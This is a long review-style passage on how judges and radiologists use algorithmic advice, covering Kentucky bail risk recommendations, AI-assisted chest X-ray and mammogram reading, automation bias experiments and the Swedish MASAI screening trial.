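A change in Kentucky law makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a risk score. The state has used risk assessments since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011 the assessment was a checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail, described the case and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

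From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 Kentucky bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, before and after a law recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Before the law, 31% of these defendants were spared money bail. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Judges still required money bail in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

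That estimate may also reflect the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, who had similar scores but received different advice. After the law, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 points, partly because judges were told that one group was moderate risk and the other high risk. The 6.2-point increase in that gap is the estimated effect of the recommendation.

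Albright then adjusted for judges who had not heard the risk level before the law. At the line between low and moderate risk, where the advice was the same on both sides, the gap in leniency before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, so she inferred that judges had already been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. With this adjustment, the recommendation's estimated effect is an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points in the share of defendants avoiding money bail. This is a relative increase of 30 to 40%, since 16% of defendants just above the line where the advice changes avoided money bail. The range is less exact than it looks, because it assumes the 80% and the other estimates are exact, and the data cover less than three months before the law.

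A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Defendants charged with minor offences who had no risk factors were obviously low risk, so a low-risk rating gave the judge almost no new information. The law still raised their chance of avoiding money bail by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Who takes the blame for a mistake

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced judges' personal liability, meaning the blame they expect if a decision goes wrong. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

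chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention,

where both costs are costs to the judge's own reputation. If someone released without money bail commits a crime, the public can see the mistake. If the judge followed the legislature's recommendation, the legislature takes some of the blame. The left side shrinks, and the judge becomes more lenient without thinking the defendant any safer.

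The evidence is strong that the recommendation did more than convey information. The evidence that liability explains the effect is weaker, because Albright did not measure it. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to state a reason on the phone. Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote. This fits the liability explanation, and Kentucky's judges are also elected.

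A judge may follow advice they doubt or override advice they believe. In signal detection terms, the recommendation moved the judges' criterion. We don't know whether it changed their ability to tell good advice from bad, because Albright measured bail decisions and not what defendants did afterwards.

### The gap between Black and white defendants

Albright (2024), in an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that the recommendation raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges treated white and Black defendants with the same risk score much alike. Afterwards, a gap appeared at the scores where the recommendation applied, but not at the higher scores where it did not.

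Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If every judge had followed the recommendation, there would still have been a gap of 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

Albright found that the racial difference in the law's effect arose mostly because judges differed in their overall response to the law, rather than because individual judges applied the advice unequally. When she allowed each judge to have their own overall response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for defendants of either race. Their response was about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in that share. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites Kentucky's tool as a case of risk assessment worsening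 racial bias in judges' decisions, which makes it sound as though individual judges were applying the advice unequally.

An audit of a single courtroom could easily miss this kind of harm. Each judge might treat Black and white defendants the same when their scores are the same, while racial disparities grow statewide because some judges use the advice and others don't.

### Judges who changed and then changed back

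The law professor Megan Stevenson had studied the same reform earlier, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), and found that judges changed their bail practice when the law took effect, then drifted back towards their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory. But an American Constitution Society (2018) brief on Kentucky and Virginia concludes that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

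Defendants who could have paid money bail would have been released anyway, so sparing them bail does not reduce the number of people in jail. This may be one reason why a large change in bail decisions produced a small change in that number. Albright's main figure is consistent with the drift, because it averages over two years and a large early effect could have faded within that time.

If anything, the drift restored the judges' independence rather than eroding it. Whether that was good depends on whether their old habits were better than the advice, and the change in override rates alone is not enough to tell.

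### When a judge has aims that the score leaves out

A recommendation combines a prediction with a choice about how much risk to accept. In Kentucky, the legislature recommended leniency for 90% of defendants at a time when judges granted it to 32%. Matching the judges' existing practice would have required a cutoff score of about 4 instead of 14. A judge who rejected the recommendation might have agreed with the prediction but disagreed with the legislature about acceptable risk.

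This objection is stronger for sentencing, because the law there allows several aims, including punishment in proportion to blame and the prevention of future crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores at sentencing in Virginia. Judges responded to the scores, but they systematically gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high risk of reoffending would suggest. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. A researcher who scored those sentences only on reoffending would count the leniency as bad prediction, even though the judges may have understood the risk.

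The objection is weaker in bail cases, where the law permits judges narrower aims, though these vary by place. Imai and colleagues note that Arizona's judges consider both missed court dates and new crime, while the New York statute they cite concerns only missed court dates. A New York judge who releases someone likely to return to court but also likely to be arrested again has made no legal mistake, so a study that counts every new arrest as an error would be using the wrong standard.

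In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Leniency towards the young cannot explain the poor results, because they also appeared among older defendants. Judges also made harsher decisions after an unrelated violent arrest, which no lawful aim explains.

The fact that judges have several aims is therefore a good reason to doubt a sentencing study that finds they perform poorly, but a weaker reason to doubt a bail study that uses the outcomes named in local law. Anyone who defends overrides by citing other aims also needs evidence that judges were pursuing them. An aim such as leniency towards the young leaves a pattern that researchers can look for, as Stevenson and Doleac did. If judges in the same court depart from the risk score in unrelated directions, a shared lawful purpose is unlikely to be the explanation.

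## Chest X-rays: radiologists who could not combine their reading with the AI's

Studies of judges rarely show what a judge would have decided about the same defendant without the algorithm's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and some of the radiologists read the same X-rays both ways. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. Unlike most of the bail judges, the radiologists had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

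### The experiment

The 227 radiologists were working professionals, most employed by companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers had trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each condition on a list. The main results concern two broad conditions, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

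Radiologists saw each X-ray either by itself or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. For each medical condition, the radiologists moved a slider to show how likely it was and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

The radiologists worked in three groups:

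- 159 of them read 60 patients each, 15 with each combination of information, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 read 60 patients with all four combinations, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. This gap, or wash-out, gave them time to forget earlier readings. It seems to have worked, because AI predictions from one session had no visible effect on readings in the next.
- 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

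All the radiologists studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's predictions, learned how accurate the AI was and passed a short test on how it worked. Only 16% said afterwards they thought it was inaccurate. No patient's care depended on the answers, but the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read these X-rays for Stanford. Offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no measurable difference.

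### Expert agreement as the standard

To decide which readings were right, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to read every X-ray along with the clinical history. A condition counted as present if the probabilities they gave it averaged above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists, who may be wrong. The researchers had no proof of disease for most conditions. Only imaging, surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart, for example, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill.

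By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AI scored 0.85, and a statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own readings scored 0.88, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

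Seeing the AI's predictions brought radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but no closer to the specialists' verdicts, which the researchers scored as 0% or 100%. Without the AI or the clinical history, the radiologists' probabilities differed from those verdicts by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows how this average changed when the researchers added either the AI's predictions or the history, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers are improvements.

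| Standard for a right reading | Share of radiologists the AI beat | Effect of AI predictions (points) | Effect of clinical history (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists (main result) | 78% | +0.3 (0.4) | −0.9 (0.4) |
| Five specialists, clear verdicts only | 61% | +0.7 (0.4) | −0.4 (0.4) |
| Five specialists, condition present above 30% | 78% | −0.1 (0.4) | −1.1 (0.4) |
| Other participants who saw the history | 43% | +0.8 (0.4) | −1.4 (0.4) |
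| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +1.9 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.4) |

Whether the AI outperforms the radiologists depends heavily on who sets the standard for a correct reading. If the other participants set it, the AI beats slightly less than half of the radiologists. The finding that AI assistance does not improve readings depends less on the standard. The main exception is a standard that uses the specialists' average probability without converting it to a yes or no, under which assistance improved readings by 0.6 points.

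Clinical history improved the radiologists' readings as judged against the standard set by five specialists, which is direct evidence that private information can be useful. However, the specialists had also seen the history, so it may have brought the radiologists' readings closer to theirs without making them more accurate. The benefit disappears when the standard comes from participants who saw only the X-ray.

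Measuring error as the distance from a yes-or-no verdict also rewards low answers. The specialists found the two main conditions in about 15% of cases, so someone who always answered 0% would be off by about 15 points, less than the radiologists were. By AUC, which does not reward low answers in this way, the AI seems to have helped somewhat. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analysed data from 140 of the radiologists across 15 conditions. When they sorted the radiologists into five groups by unassisted AUC, the AI raised AUC in three groups by about 0.02 to 0.07, more than chance would easily explain. The finding of no average benefit therefore applies to the probabilities radiologists stated, and their ability to rank patients, which AUC measures, may have improved.

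### When the AI helped and when it did harm

The average effect combines gains and losses that cancelled out. When the AI's prediction was confidently negative (a probability below 20%), seeing it brought radiologists' assessments closer to the specialists'. When the prediction was uncertain (roughly 20% to 60%), seeing it made radiologists' own probability estimates less accurate and led to more wrong follow-up decisions.

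Agarwal and colleagues also sorted cases by what the same radiologist had said without the AI. Assistance helped when the radiologist had been unsure and did harm when the radiologist had been confident that the condition was absent. Some of this pattern may be reversion to the mean, a statistical effect that Yu and colleagues describe. A radiologist who happens to read an X-ray unusually well the first time will probably do worse the second time, with or without an AI. Sorting by the AI's prediction avoids this problem because the prediction does not depend on how well the radiologist reads the image.

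A radiologist who correctly combined their own reading with the AI's prediction would not, on average, do worse with the AI in any of these groups, because they could ignore a prediction that added nothing. The radiologists must therefore have made some mistake in using the predictions.

### A formula for updating on the AI's advice

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues used a formula from research on how people revise their beliefs. It works with odds, so a 20% probability becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. In simplified form:

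final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b* × (odds from the radiologist's own reading)^*d*

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. The exponents *b* and *d* are the weights the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence and to their own reading. A radiologist who combines the two correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger.

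Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely (odds of 0.25), and the AI provides new evidence with a strength of 4. The correct odds are now 4 × 0.25 = 1, or a probability of 50%. A radiologist with a *d* of 1 and the *b* of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated would arrive at about 26%.

This radiologist has wasted most of the AI's help but has not been harmed by it. With automation neglect alone, the radiologist moves the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so the final estimate always lies between the first estimate and the correct one. If the radiologist recommends follow-up above 25%, the AI changes the decision to the one a perfect reader would make. If the cutoff is 33%, the decision stays the same and the radiologist misses a chance to improve it. The AI does not turn a good decision into a bad one in either case, given the information available to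 the radiologist and the AI. Automation bias can do this, because it can move the estimate past the correct one and over the cutoff.

### Counting the same shadow twice

The second error, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading, even though both come from the same image.

Suppose a condition is present in 15% of patients, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts the probability at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same shadow alone. The correct final answer is still 30%. But the AI's prediction is twice the usual rate, so a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence and gives it full weight will multiply the odds by about 2.4, raising the estimate to 51%. With a weight of 0.26, the estimate rises to 35%.

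If missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the sensible cutoff for follow-up is a probability of about 33%. The radiologist would have been right not to recommend follow-up at 30%, but now recommends it at 35%. Automation neglect makes the error smaller in this example, so training that only persuaded radiologists to give the AI more weight would make their estimate worse.

This error can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. If an X-ray looks suspicious to the radiologist, an AI prediction of 30% might be low for X-rays that look that suspicious, and the radiologist should then lower the estimate. But a radiologist who compares the 30% only with the usual rate of 15% will raise it. Agarwal and colleagues found that seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' average probability, while correct use of both sources would have lowered it.

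### How well the data support the two errors

The estimates come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI. To estimate what someone who used both sources perfectly would have said, the researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unassisted probabilities. They compared versions of the formula with and without dependence neglect. The version with dependence neglect fitted far better, with estimated weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own reading. Only this version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions.

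Agarwal and colleagues considered whether radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's were higher but never lowered them, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed diagnosis. That would explain some of the harm, but radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent.

The evidence for automation neglect is less secure. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' stated probabilities for overconfidence or underconfidence, the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 and 0.64, though the version with dependence neglect still fitted best. The proof that automation neglect can't cause harm also requires a *d* of exactly 1, and the main estimate of 0.88 is clearly lower. A radiologist with that weight discounts their own reading slightly whenever the AI is present, which can by itself lead to some wrong decisions. The researchers had not included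 this part of the analysis in their preregistered plan.

### A different failure from random overriding

The radiologists gave probabilities rather than accepting or rejecting a recommendation, so the experiment provides no override rates or direct measure of discrimination. Among X-rays with similar AI predictions, they gave higher probabilities to those in which the specialists found the condition, both with and without AI assistance. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI's predictions lacked, and their departures from those predictions were not random.

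These radiologists resemble the reviewer in the earlier worked example whose overrides were better than random but who still made fewer right decisions than the AI alone. By the specialists' standard, most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's predictions. The averages hide differences between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI's assistance.

### Giving each X-ray to the radiologist or to the AI

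If radiologists combine the two sources badly, a hospital might do better by keeping the sources apart. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which of three options would be best for each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. The best option is the one with the lowest total of

(cost of a missed diagnosis × expected errors) + cost of the radiologist's time.

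The researchers valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which is roughly the ratio implied by the radiologists' own follow-up decisions.

For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI. Dividing cases to minimise errors would also save $4.90 of radiologist time per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read every case.

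The result depends on the errors radiologists make when combining their own reading with the AI's. Without those errors, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the AI. Even then, if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because a radiologist would not change the decision.

This is a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital has tested the policy in this study. It treats one condition at a time, but a radiologist normally looks for everything on an X-ray, so letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves no time if someone must still check the same image for a broken rib. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. The calculation also uses the specialists' verdicts, the standard by which the AI looks best.

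### Which radiologists benefited

Radiologists who use the AI well are hard to identify in advance, so a hospital could not easily give it only to them. Yu and colleagues measured errors on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4. Without the AI, errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI tools before did not reliably predict who would benefit.

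Experience could still affect how much radiologists benefit from the AI. Those with six years of experience or less gained 0.2 points on average, and the others gained nothing. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be as large as 0.7 points, which would be most of the 0.8-point gap between the half of radiologists who benefited most and the half who benefited least.

Yu and colleagues also found no reliable link between how much a radiologist erred without the AI and how much the AI helped. They measured the two on separate sets of patients to avoid regression to the mean. When they used the same patients for both, the estimated link was over four times as strong, making it appear that weaker radiologists benefited much more. Many claims that AI helps the weakest users most could be wrong for this reason.

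The AI's own errors mattered more. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual conditions studied. Although the radiologists may have given the AI too little weight on average, they did not reliably avoid being misled by its mistakes. The same problem appears in mammography experiments with wrong suggestions.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, returned to the question with all 227 radiologists and also measured the gap between their average confidence and their actual accuracy. Someone who is 90% confident on average and right 90% of the time has no gap. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from the AI than equally accurate radiologists with larger gaps, and less accurate radiologists gained more than more accurate ones with similar gaps. A typical difference between radiologists in either accuracy or gap size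 was associated with a difference of about half a percentage point in improvement.

This makes sense, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice. But the evidence is modest. The link was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured self-knowledge in another common way, or when he included only the 33 radiologists who read every patient under all four conditions.

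Martin's figures also show average accuracy rising from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the main result, because the rise could simply mean that radiologists answered "absent" more often. He counted yes-or-no answers across 15 conditions, most of them rare. Answering "absent" every time would have been right about 94% of the time, based on the rates of each condition in the supplementary tables to Yu and colleagues' *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*.

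### Overrides in a working hospital system

All of the results above come from one experiment with one AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied real decisions by nearly 400 radiologists on more than 100,000 scans, as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected about half, while others accepted nearly all.

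Some of the overrides look doubtful. When radiologists had diagnosed an embolism and the AI had not, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no embolism. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared a real clot, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't. The 54% is therefore not an error rate, and it can't be used to judge whether these overrides were better or worse than chance.

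The fall in rejections is equally hard to interpret. Radiologists may have learned to give the AI's evidence proper weight, or they may have begun to check it less carefully as the number of scans each read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected findings were real embolisms in each period.

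## Mammograms: wrong suggestions in an experiment, gains in a screening trial

Researchers can judge a reviewer's overrides only if they know which advice was wrong. Hospital records often don't show this, but in an experiment researchers can plant the errors themselves. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did so with mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) and found that radiologists at every level of experience were much less accurate when a supposed AI gave them a wrong suggestion. Yet in a Swedish screening trial of more than 105,000 women, radiologists working with a real AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without one. The results are compatible because the experiment isolated cases where the advice was wrong, while the trial averaged over all cases.

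### Suggestions that seemed to come from an AI

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, on which 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 is intermediate, and 4 and 5 mean suspected cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last two columns are rough arithmetic from those figures.

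| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Right suggestions overridden | Correct overall on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | about 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have rated 70% of the 40 correctly. Only the very experienced radiologists did as well as that.

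The figures near 80% are the radiologists' accuracy on mammograms shown with a right suggestion. The comparison does not include their accuracy without suggestions. The gap of up to 60 percentage points therefore overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the help from right ones and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of mammograms.

Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a real clinic, following such a suggestion could lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

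### Deference rather than random overriding

The striking failure in this experiment was that radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions, whereas the bail judges did harm by overriding advice they should have followed.

The very experienced group could clearly tell some of the wrong suggestions from the right ones. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave a correct rating 45.5% of the time, which required overriding it, so they overrode at least 45.5% of the wrong suggestions. They overrode only 17.7% of the right ones, a difference of at least 27.8 percentage points.

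For the inexperienced group, the same calculation gives a minimum discrimination of about zero, but their overrides still carried some information. If they rejected wrong suggestions only as often as right ones, about 20% of the time, they chose the correct category nearly every time they rejected a wrong one. Radiologists choosing at random would usually have picked another wrong category, because BI-RADS has several. If the group rejected wrong suggestions more often than right ones, their discrimination was positive. In both cases, they overrode too few of the wrong suggestions.

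### The limits of planted errors

The AI's ten correct answers at the start gave the radiologists good reason to trust it. An AI that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the opening misled them about its later accuracy. The experiment shows that radiologists who have seen an AI do well can go on trusting it when its advice is bad, but it can't show how much of that trust was unreasonable.

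The error rate also limits the result. Sánchez points out that the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The total harm from deference is the AI's error rate multiplied by the accuracy the reader loses per error. If the loss per error stayed the same, an AI that was wrong in 3% of cases would do a tenth of the harm. But the loss might be larger, because radiologists who meet an error once a week may be less alert to it than those who meet one every few minutes.

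Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. Researchers can attach a wrong category to an easy image, but a real AI probably makes more of its mistakes on images that are hard for people too. The experiment would then overestimate how often readers catch real errors.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms with advice from a real AI. Without telling the radiologists, they shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases, and the least experienced were again the most susceptible. The figure fell to about 17% when heatmaps showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI. But practice may explain part of the improvement. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*,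 the radiologists read the same mammograms unaided, then with the AI, then with the heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions.

### When a real AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included real AI errors instead of invented ones. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

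On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. For a typical reader, that is a drop from 10 of the 14 cancers to five or six. The study recorded what the readers had decided alone, so it shows that they had found many of these cancers and then passed over them when the AI marked nothing there. This makes it better evidence of negative consultations than the experiment with the supposed AI.

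In the false-alarm cases, the AI had marked something on every healthy woman's mammogram, yet readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI and only 21% without it. The marks came with suspicion scores, and low scores may have reassured readers more than the marks alarmed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read it without the AI, and only two did so with it.

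Both changes were towards recalling fewer women, so part of the loss on missed cancers could come from readers using a stricter criterion for recall in the second round. Every reader did the round without AI first, so the order of the rounds could also have affected the results. The study included only six healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, so it provides little evidence about how readers behave in this situation, the most common one in screening.

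Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, uses the eye-tracking results to explain the missed cancers. But the fixation rate was only about 6% lower with the AI, which seems small beside the 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, which counting fixations would hardly detect.

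Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience working with AI and that the researchers tested only one company's product. The researchers also deliberately filled the test with AI errors. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared aided and unaided reading of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that average accuracy was higher with the AI. A reader's average accuracy can rise even if they do much worse on the cases the AI gets wrong.

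### A trial in a national screening programme

The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is normal in Europe. In the other group, an AI called Transpara helped determine how many radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

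| Result | With AI (53,043 women) | Two radiologists without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
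| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers while doing 44% less reading, with almost no increase in false positives. The confidence interval for the increase in cancers is 9% to 51%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Interval cancers are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. They were the trial's main outcome because they include the cancers that screening missed. The researchers set out to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more of them. It had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly meets the target but doesn't establish that the AI reduced interval cancers.

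The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret for the same reason. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so may be cancers that would have surfaced after more than two years, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may never have caused trouble, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

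The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet grown into surrounding tissue, and none of this increase was in the lowest grade. But Gommers and colleagues found no clear improvement in sensitivity for in situ cancers, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

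### Sorting cases instead of suggesting an answer

Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Most of the reduction in work came from this rule, since about 92% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. By then the radiologist had already looked at the whole image, and could check a mark by looking at that area. In the experiment with the supposed AI, radiologists saw a finished answer with nothing specific to check.

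Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores to create what they call a "beneficial bias", so that the radiologists would be slower to recall women at low risk and less ready to dismiss a suspicious finding in women at high risk. If the score is wrong, however, the same bias makes a miss more likely.

The radiologists often overrode the AI. It flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall all of these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9%, overriding the AI about 400 times. Even if all of the roughly 82 interval cancers in the whole AI group had been among these 400 women, at least 80% of the overrides would have been for women with no cancer diagnosed during follow-up. Recalling all 400 would have raised the number of recalls by more than a third. Hernström and colleagues reasonably conclude that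 radiologists should keep the final decision. Testing whether these overrides were also better than chance would require knowing how many of the flagged women who were recalled had cancer.

The trial compares two complete ways of organising screening, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from the scores, the marks or the instruction to recall. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the reading process raised detection by only 4 to 5%. They suggest that the results differed because of the software or how it fitted into the work. The trial also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

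The saving also would not apply everywhere. A radiologist interviewed by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) points out that having two radiologists read each mammogram is not routine in the United States, so there is usually no second reading to remove.

### Losses that an average can hide

A cancer with a low score was harder to detect in the AI group. One radiologist read the mammogram instead of two, knew that the AI considered the woman low risk and, if the score was below 8, got no marks at the end. This resembles the situation where the British readers' sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Low risk scores may also change how carefully people search. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, notes that people miss more targets when they are rarer.

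Average sensitivity could rise despite such a loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 women have cancer and the AI gives low scores to 10 of them. Without AI, radiologists find 7 of these 10 cancers and 67 of the other 90, or 74 in all. With AI, they find only 4 of the 10 but 77 of the 90, or 81 in all. Overall sensitivity rises by about as much as it did in the trial, but for women whose cancer the AI misses, the chance of detection falls from 70% to 40%.

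Nobody has shown that this happened in Sweden. Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities, including extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see (71.1% with AI, 60% without), according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). However, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40), a difference that could easily be chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives lower scores to these tumours, which are often faint, but an earlier study did not support this.

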